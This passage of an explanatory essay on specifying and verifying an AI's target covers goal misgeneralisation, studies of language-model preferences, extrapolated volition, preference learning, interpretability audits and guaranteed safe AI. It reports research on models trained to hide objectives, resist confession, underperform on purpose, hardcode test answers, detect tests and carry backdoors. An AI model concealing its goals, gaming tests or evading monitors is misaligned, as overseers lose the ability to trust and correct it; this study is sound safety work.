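The same could happen in training. Suppose developers train a system to find the exits of mazes, and every exit has a lamp above it. For complicated mazes, a program that plans a route may score better than any fixed set of habits, so training favours planning. A program that plans needs some criterion for a good route. "Reach the exit" and "reach the lamp" earn identical scores, so the scores can't determine which criterion the program learns. If lamps are easier to recognise than exits, it may well learn "reach the lamp". In a maze with a lamp in a dead end, the system would use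 all its skill to plan a route to that lamp instead of the exit.

The paper separated two problems that had often been treated as one: getting the written objective to match the intention, and getting the system's own target to match the written objective. Under the four claims, the first belongs to specification and the second to implementation. The argument is theoretical and shows only that a mismatch is possible. It applies most clearly to systems that search, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a large neural network does.

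### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from human feedback, offer a way to test some of this. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models a set of 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the descriptions two at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order. They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

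Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle 25 per cent of the time. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

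Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, although it may deny this when asked directly. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

Critics objected that the order of the options often affected the answers more than their content did. One of them asked a smaller OpenAI model whether it would rather hear that somebody had been saved from a terminal illness or that it was about to receive $30, and the answer depended heavily on which option came first. He added that choosing the money was defensible, since people survive illnesses every day and hearing about one more adds little information. The researchers replied that a model which always picks the first option is indifferent but has no other way to show it in a forced choice, and that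 averaging over both orders records this indifference. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but it doesn't show that the model understood the question as a choice between two futures. Transitivity doesn't show this either, because a model could choose transitively by always picking the longer description, which nobody would take as evidence that it valued length.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) removed one weakness by making models carry out the tasks they chose. Across 20 models from ten providers, more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Developers often reward models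 for doing tedious tasks, so the dislike of tedium has no obvious source in the training objective. This fits the idea that training can produce preferences nobody intended, although a tendency to avoid tedious work is very different from a target that the model plans to achieve.

More detailed tests reveal more inconsistency in models' preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined how often a model makes each choice. If a model has one ranking with random noise, and it chooses *i* over *j* 70 per cent of the time and *j* over *k* 80 per cent, it should choose *i* over *k* at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models tested violated this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question were held fixed. When asked to choose the victim of a runaway car, one model sacrificed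 a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, so its choices formed a cycle.

The researchers suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time, as in the paradox of voting. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although every voter is consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for one model, 4.89 for another, and 2.57 for humans. The higher figures are less certain because the method became less reliable in tests with five rankings. The effective number was also 4.86 for one model's judgements of which American city has more people. That question has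 one right answer, so at least some of the extra rankings must reflect confusion rather than competing values.

Other recent studies also give mixed results. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models behave more coherently across settings. But in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), only 36 of 60 sets of moral judgements from five models fitted a transitive ranking, and some principles moved between the most and least serious positions. *Do Models Have Coherent Values?* describes a test with three options, one of which is an improved version of another. If an agent with coherent values prefers the original to the third option, it can't also prefer the third option to the improved version. By this test, models "have some way to go". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It distinguishes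 coherence about the content of an economic choice from indifference to irrelevant features of how the choice is presented, and finds that models do clearly worse on the latter.

Even a coherent ranking may not guide a model's behaviour in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. If the utilities worked as motives, the models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked highly. Independent judges, who didn't know which outcome was on offer, preferred the entry written for the high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable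 from chance. Entries written when the model was urged to do its best won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

This is the strongest evidence so far against treating these utilities as optimisation targets. It isn't conclusive, since a model may not have believed in the sponsor, and the seven models did not include the most capable systems of 2026. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the preferences such experiments measure may belong to the character a model is playing. It reports a direction in two models' internal activity that predicted which tasks the models would choose. When a model was playing an evil character, pushing its activity along this direction made it more evil.

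Language models therefore have preferences in the sense of stable tendencies to choose some options over others, and these tendencies generally become more coherent as models improve. No one has shown that a model pursues one ranking across different kinds of activity. The implementation claim requires such a ranking, so it isn't yet clear that these systems have a single target for designers to get right.

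### Why a good target is hard to write down

Even if designers could give an AI any target they liked, they would still have to choose one. The complexity and fragility of value are the main reasons for thinking this choice is hard.

Muehlhauser and Helm used a thought experiment to argue that human values are complex. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce, exactly and for ever, whatever consistent moral principles it is given. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If it is to minimise suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it is to satisfy people's desires, the genie may find it easier to rewire everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because people's existing desires are inconsistent and conflict with one another.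 Philosophers have found unacceptable consequences in every simple moral theory so far, and Muehlhauser and Helm took this as a sign that no short principle captures what people want.

The AI that learns to make humans smile shows how such a mistake could get into a trained system. If its developers reward it using pictures of people smiling because they are happy, "happy people", "smiling human faces" and "this arrangement of light and dark" all fit the pictures equally well. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI, once powerful, would make tiny smiley faces, which don't require any people, rather than keep people happy against their will. He contrasted this with the story *With Folded Hands*, in which the makers of robots succeed in giving them the target they chose, protecting people from all pain and distress, but leave out people's liberty.

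Fragility concerns how much value is lost when something is left out. Yudkowsky imagined human values as a sum of hundreds of components. In his example, a list of ten commandments might roughly transfer the first ten to an AI, which would then totally disregard the rest. The loss depends on how the components combine. Suppose that five things matter and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them. An even split gives each of them 20, while an AI that ignores one gives 25 to each of the other four. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, ignoring one reduces it by about 11 per cent. If it is the product of the five amounts, ignoring one reduces it to zero.

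Some human values do seem to work like the product. Art, friendship and pleasure would be worth little in a world where nobody was conscious. Others surely don't, since a future without cheesecake could still be very good. The phone-number analogy in MIRI's post depends on most values being of the first kind, which none of the early texts establishes. On the other hand, the calculation lets the neglected value fall only to zero, whereas an AI that prevented harm by locking people up would make things worse.

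Language models have weakened one part of the case for complexity. Unlike the genie, which takes every instruction literally, a current model understands that someone who asks for less suffering doesn't want to die. Mazeika and colleagues note that many researchers came to think models could pick up an approximation of shared norms from enough data, and that the old discussion of how to teach values faded. So designers may not need to write out human values by hand. They would still need the AI to aim at what it has learned about those values, and its understanding would have to remain accurate under a powerful search for the highest-scoring outcome.

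### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can list what is good, designers could give the AI a procedure for working it out, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. This also allows for the designers' own moral views being wrong, as many people's confident views on slavery once were.

The shortest such procedure would be an instruction to become intelligent, find out what "friendly" means, and do that. A superintelligence would presumably understand this instruction better than the designers who wrote it. But they have to give it to the first version, which must already aim to follow the instruction as they meant it. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its starting code, so the procedure has to be good enough from the beginning.

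Yudkowsky's proposal was coherent extrapolated volition. It starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want. Suppose that Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is really in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky called his volition. The AI would build a model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change under four improvements:

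- The person *knew more*. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- The person *thought faster*. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a much simpler way.
- The person *were more the person they wished to be*. Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His extrapolated volition wouldn't include the murder.
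- People *had grown up farther together*. People change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so this isn't a simple majority vote.

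Yudkowsky used three provisional quantities to describe how far the AI should trust a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, for example a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. He would accept a short-distance wish as soon as he heard the explanation, need a long education to see the point of a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

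All three should weaken the AI's licence to act, but they should weaken instructions to do something much more than instructions not to. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

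The proposal was only for a starting procedure, whose main task would be to work out what humanity wants to replace it with. The replacement might be a better way to extrapolate wishes, a legal system or no AI at all. Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and added a note that his rules for balancing wishes probably belonged to one possible future and not to the starting procedure, where they might make it too hard to replace a mistake.

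### Objections to extrapolation

People's volitions may not converge. Two people who knew everything and had thought for a thousand years might still disagree about liberty, God or the treatment of animals, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on which argument he heard first. Yudkowsky replied that the procedure acts only where volitions agree and otherwise keeps options open. He guessed that agreement would be most likely where the need is most obvious. For example, someone who had never seen a paperclip still wouldn't want a solar system full of them. Acting only on agreement limits the harm from disagreement, but if volitions agree on little more than avoiding extinction, the AI may prevent disasters without doing much other good. If they agree on nothing, the attempt should fail safely, but the designers would still have no target.

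Choosing this procedure over another is also a value judgement. Designers must decide whether to include only adults or also infants or chimpanzees, how far to extrapolate, and how to weigh a strong wish against a common one. Yudkowsky accepted most of this, writing that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision and that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones. He defended his choice by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a moral mistake. He would tell them to include everyone and to extrapolate far enough to escape their own errors, and he thought he should do the same.

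The argument supports the procedure as fair, but a fair procedure can still produce a bad result. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might then let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" and declined to rule it out in advance, because programmers who keep adjusting the procedure until they like the answer are imposing their own. The main safeguard he suggested was a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or refuse it. Programmers could also refuse to run the system. Under the specification claim, this is a serious gap, because designers who can't rule out such a result before launch can't be nearly certain of a friendly one.

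Stuart Armstrong raised a more general problem in the post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. A process of moral reflection usually stops when the resulting morality is consistent and, by its own standards, needs no further change. This condition doesn't refer to the values the process started with, so a monstrous morality can meet it as well as a good one.

Errors along the way make the problem worse, because reflection keeps changing an unstable set of values until it reaches a stable one, even if it gets there by mistake. Someone who values both individual freedom and the survival of traditional cultures will sometimes find that the two conflict. If he drops one of them completely, the conflict disappears, and so does his reason to bring the lost value back. Even rare errors add up. If each of a thousand steps of reflection carries a 0.1 per cent chance of permanently losing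 a particular value, the chance of still having it at the end is about 37 per cent.

Armstrong listed several kinds of reply: preventing the errors, settling most of the values in advance, staying close to the starting point, or learning to recognise bad end states and avoid them. Yudkowsky's distance and his Last Judge both tie the result to people as they are now, so his proposal already does some of this. But it also lets the procedure rewrite itself, which could remove the tie. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that resolving an inconsistency should never make a morality simpler, to keep values from being dropped. Another gave the counterexample of someone who has one set of moral rules for people of one race and a different set for everyone else. Giving up that distinction would make his morality both simpler and better.

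Others in the same discussion doubted that values should have an end state. Societies have never reached one, and it may be better to ask what process of change people would endorse.

### Learning preferences instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a target that doesn't require extrapolating anyone to a final state. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, with a range of hypotheses about them. Whenever someone acts, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely.

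When such a machine is uncertain what its owner wants, it has a reason to ask him. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the owner if he wants it and −20 if he doesn't, and the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that he does. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If asking reduces the value by 1, and the machine then acts only if the owner agrees, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5, so it asks. Similar reasoning can give it a reason to let people switch it off, which is relevant to corrigibility.

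This proposal stays much closer than Yudkowsky's to what people want now, and it can begin working before anyone has settled what humanity would conclude after ideal reflection. Both proposals fix the target as "what people want", in some sense, and let the AI's beliefs about what that is change. The AI can therefore correct early mistakes about what people want, provided it is right about what would count as evidence of a mistake.

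That condition is hard to meet. People often act against their own preferences, and a machine that ignored this would conclude that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. The machine needs an account of how people make mistakes, which it can't get from behaviour alone, because different preferences combined with different mistakes can produce the same action. Deciding whether a smoker prefers smoking, or prefers health but is weak-willed, is partly a value judgement. Russell's proposal also needs a way to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and a rule against changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

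The machine in the example also stops asking once it is sure enough that its owner wants the action. At 99 per cent certainty, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 8.9. Stopping is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified. But if none of its initial hypotheses matches what people want, more evidence may only make it more confident in a false one. A broad range of hypotheses reduces this risk, though the designers would have to know that the range was broad enough.

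One practical approach is to have a language model estimate a person's preferences from what he says, for example by putting a price on each flight or apartment he might choose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found that no single utility function could reproduce the estimates. A machine that relied on them would have no consistent picture of its owner's preferences, even for choices like these.

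## What it would take to know an AI's target

A team that builds a friendly AI by luck meets every part of the requirement except knowing the AI's target. To meet that part too, the team would have to find out before launch what the AI's search over actions selects for. The team could look for evidence in the AI's behaviour, its internal workings, or a proof about its code.

### From an intention to an outcome

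In 2005 Yudkowsky asked for a calibrated model that puts nearly all its probability on friendly outcomes, but he didn't expect the system's parts to be perfect. He compared the task with the engineer Eric Drexler's work in *Nanosystems*, a book that designs computer parts out of carbon atoms. Each atom behaves probabilistically, but by combining the probabilities Drexler designed a part with a 10⁻⁶⁴ probability of failure.

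A similar calculation for an AI would have to cover three links:

- Intention to specification: the specification means what the designers had in mind.
- Specification to code: the program does what the specification requires.
- Code to physical behaviour: the hardware runs the program correctly, and the program's actions have the effects that the designers assumed.

Each link can break even in a simple machine, such as a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller. The designers intend that no patient gets an overdose, so they specify that the pump never delivers more than 10 millilitres an hour. That may be too much for a small child, in which case the specification fails to capture the intention. If a programmer makes a mistake in the timer, the code violates the specification. If the motor sticks, or a nurse loads the drug at double strength, the patient gets an overdose even though the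 code is correct.

A formal proof could rule out the slip in the timer but none of the other failures, because its premises would include the limit of 10 millilitres, the way the motor works and the strength of the drug. The designers could add a mathematical description of the motor, but the proof would then depend on the real motor matching it.

At most, a proof of friendliness could show that if the hardware and the world behave as the designers described them, the AI will satisfy the specification they wrote. It would not show that the description is accurate or that satisfying the specification is good for anyone, so "provably friendly" does not mean, as people often assume, that the outcome will certainly be good. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the same message, calling the binding between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable" because human intelligence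 has the same faults.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification guaranteed that bugs would not make the software fail, but the engineers had no proof that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50 per cent chance of failure to roughly 40 per cent.

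Engineers can make hardware much more reliable by duplicating it. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and uses the majority value, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. This works because the flips are independent. Three programmers who check a specification against their intentions are much less independent, since they have probably read the same books and may overlook the same mistake. Adding checkers therefore reduces errors in the specification less than adding copies reduces errors in the hardware.

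### What tests can show

Tests measure what the finished system does, so testing seems to cover all three links at once. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably less than one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. It has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million, so three million miles without a failure would justify about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

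Both figures hold only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input. The backdoor can be made cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know that input.

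These examples concern how often a system fails. Finding out what it aims at is harder, because a test result is evidence about the target only if a system with a different target would probably have behaved differently. The cleaning robot, for example, might aim at clean floors or at a clean camera image. Its makers think the two are equally likely, and a robot with either target would pass an ordinary test 99 per cent of the time. If the robot passes a thousand such tests, its makers still have no reason to favour either target.

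A better test would give the robot a ladder and a sheet of paper, which it could use to cover the camera lens. Suppose a robot that aims for a clean image would cover the lens nine times out of ten, and one that aims for clean floors never would. If the two aims started out equally likely and the robot leaves the lens alone, the odds are now ten to one that it aims for clean floors. One such test can provide more evidence than a thousand ordinary ones, but someone must first think of a situation in which the two aims would lead to different behavior.

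An AI smarter than its designers could find opportunities that they hadn't thought of and so hadn't tested for. It would also face situations that its weaker predecessors never met, partly because the use of powerful AI would change the world. The designers can't run the decisive tests on the weaker version because it lacks the relevant abilities, and by the time they can run them on the stronger one, it may be too late to act on a bad result.

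A system could also recognise that it is in a test and behave well for that reason. Researchers have found that recent language models can often tell tests from real use. If a system with a bad target would recognise and pass every test, then passing is no evidence that a system's target is good. A failed test is still very informative, so testing is much better at showing that a target is wrong than that it is right.

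### Looking inside the model

Even if two targets produce the same behaviour in every test, the system's internals may still differ. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics, such as AI regulation.

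In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a hidden objective in this way. They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when the grades were mistaken. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. The successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the other team could only send it messages. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features, although sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques available.

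This was encouraging, since the model was hiding its objective from people who didn't know what to look for. But it was only one model, and the researchers had implanted the objective partly through documents that described it. A team that could search the training data could find something close to the answer there. No such documents exist for a target that arises by accident. Auditors without access to a model's internals also failed in another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, where they had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

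People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version with an AI as the auditor. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained each into a language model in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned from documents about the behaviour and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor, a small Claude model, questioned each one and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

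With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful tool raised that to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. A helper program wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models that had gone through the stronger method.

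The auditor sometimes failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The tool helped much more in another case, where the auditor discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the sparse autoencoder, but in only 1 of 16 by conversation.

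These success rates give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should raise a team's confidence that its system has a good target. In the earlier example, thirty of the hundred teams have a system with a bad target. An audit with a 51.3 per cent success rate, the average for the easiest group of models in *AuditBench*, would miss about 15 of the thirty. If all seventy good systems also pass, 17 per cent of the systems that pass would be bad. With the 22.2 per cent success rate for the hardest group, the audit would miss about 23, and 25 per cent of the systems that pass would be bad. A clean audit could raise a team's confidence from 70 per cent to 83 per cent at best. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a real auditor has no answer key to show which of ten guesses is right.

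Reading a model's internals is useful only if it reveals something that people couldn't learn by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models. Each had learned a hidden rule for answering yes-or-no questions from ten pieces of information, such as whether to buy a car given its price, age and colour. Some models had also learned to explain their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule with confidence. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict its answers to other questions.

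When the model's explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that inspected its internals. When the explanations were missing or false, the best tools improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools used gradients, which measure how much a small change to each piece of information would alter the answer. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, nor did several other methods. The analysis suggests that these methods mostly detected which facts were in the question, such as the car's colour, rather than which of them decided the answer.

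The paper also proves a limit on what any such tool can add. Let *A* be the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the model's answers and explanations, and *A*′ the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ *A*′ − *A* ≤ √(*I*/2)

where *I* is the amount of information that the tool's output adds about the model's new answers, beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the tool can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, the tool adds nothing, however impressive its output looks. The theorem doesn't imply that *I* is small for real systems, but it explains why a tool can describe a model's activity in great detail without helping anyone predict what it will do.

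All these experiments used models in which researchers had planted a behaviour, because that is the only way to know the right answer, but such models may be misleading. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often under every method, but some methods still made the quirks much harder for interpretability tools to find. The tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. If a target that arises naturally resembles the mixed-in quirks, the usual benchmarks make auditing look too easy.

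Planting a behaviour can also make the tools look worse than they are, because it can damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* and found that their general conversation had deteriorated and their reasoning had become noticeably unnatural. Retraining the models by a gentler method restored much of what was lost. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, then improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the failures in *Pando* may be due to the damage. Nobody yet knows whether the success rates for planted behaviours overestimate or underestimate those for natural ones.

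### Guaranteed safe AI

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. They want a similar change in AI, from relying on tests to calculating the risk. They call their proposal guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

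- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or another guarantee that people can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI proposes new settings for an electricity grid. The world model describes how demand and equipment might behave over the next hour, and the specification requires the chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million. Before anyone changes the settings, the verifier looks for a proof that the proposal meets this limit. If it doesn't find one, the operators keep the old settings.

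The proposal doesn't require anyone to know the AI's target. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if the AI remains impossible to interpret, because the verifier checks what the AI does, not why. The proposal therefore offers some of the safety of a Friendly AI without the knowledge that the original requirement demands. It still needs all three links. The verifier checks the link from specification to code, but the other two depend on the specification and the world model being right.

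The paper grades specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that encodes everything humans might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a robot not colliding with anything, are at level 3. A Friendly AI would need something close to level 7. The paper grades world models on a similar scale. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have checked all of it, and at level 4 someone has formally verified that it fits the laws of physics.

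A guarantee becomes weaker the longer it has to last. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that its conclusion holds in the real world. Errors accumulate in the same way over many steps of moral reflection. An electricity grid can get a new proof every hour, but the Friendly AI requirement covers every later version of the AI, so a constant error rate would not satisfy it.

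Dickson made five objections to the proposal. The most basic is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has produced a formal guarantee about how a machine will behave in the physical world. He also argued that the greatest dangers are too complex to model, that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions, and that AI will not solve these problems until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Finally, he pointed out that someone who receives a proof can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them.

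His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argued that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on such proposals, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biology they need would take something like a thousand years of progress. He favoured using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

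Dickson accused the proposal's supporters of expecting proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not rely on such proofs, and that a specification can itself include probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow the guarantee to be an upper limit on the chance of harm, so Dickson's criticism is mistaken on this point.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a longer answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agreed that every guarantee is about a model, but said that the model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. A proof that covers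 every possibility in the model therefore also covers the real ones.

For viruses, Ammann suggested checking every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This method would need far less computation than simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

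This is a good answer to the claim that one has to simulate everything, but it doesn't prove that the simpler model is sound. Dickson mentioned that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. A check on how viruses enter cells wouldn't cover this, so the model would leave out a real possibility. People need to know a lot of biology to find such gaps, and they can't prove that they have found them all.

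Ammann also described ways to limit the damage from an incomplete model. A monitor can compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when they differ. In one design, the verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps a simple backup controller could still take over and return the system to safety, not that the advanced AI is safe over a long period. To stop an AI from hiding a message or a trick in its answers, the verifier could require proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information.

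She proposed cryptographic authentication to match proofs with machines, though she accepted that people would still have to trust the hardware. In response to the concern that AI would come too late, she thought that systems well short of superintelligence could help experts write models and specifications. AI systems were already improving quickly at proofs, and the best score on one set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. But Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs; he had doubts about models and specifications, for which her evidence was much thinner.

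The two sides disagree less about what the approach can cover than about how valuable that would be. Ammann said that it suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She described it as a way to contain a powerful AI and get useful work out of it, not as a way to shape its goals. Because Ammann hoped to contain AIs that might manipulate people, one reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could make a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann's suggestion of accepting only unique, proven answers would help where such answers exist, but most of the advice people want from an AI isn't of this kind.

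In 2026, researchers were still working on how to get the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a plan for AIs that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error such simplification introduces, and takes this as a sign that the plan is feasible. It describes the plan as a vision rather than an existing system. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey based on 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the system's memory, planning or execution, and later updates can preserve them.

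### A trained network whose target nobody wrote

Each method has a particular difficulty with a large language model. Training produces a program made of billions of numbers, and nobody wrote down a target for it to implement. A proof can cover only the link from specification to code, and here there is no specification.

Tests can still measure how often such a network misbehaves in situations like those in the test. They can also rule out targets that don't fit its behaviour, but they can't show which of the remaining targets it has.

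An audit can provide evidence for one of the remaining targets. If features about what a grader wants are active whenever a model answers questions, its developers have good reason to suspect that it aims to please the grader. They could test this by changing those features and seeing whether the answers change as expected. But finding nothing is weaker evidence than the benchmarks suggest, because they test whether auditors can find something that is known to be there and can be described in a sentence. A target that arose in training may not correspond to any idea that people have, and nobody has measured how often audits miss targets of that kind.

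A proof about the target would require turning the network into a program that people can read. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small success of this kind with a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. They could then run the program instead of the network, so any differences between the two wouldn't matter.

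If this worked for a much larger system, it could show whether the system searches for actions and what criterion it uses. It is unclear whether a language model has an equivalent program short enough for people to understand. Even if researchers found one and could read its criterion, they would have no formal statement of friendliness to compare it with.

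## Keeping the target safe when the AI is smarter than its designers

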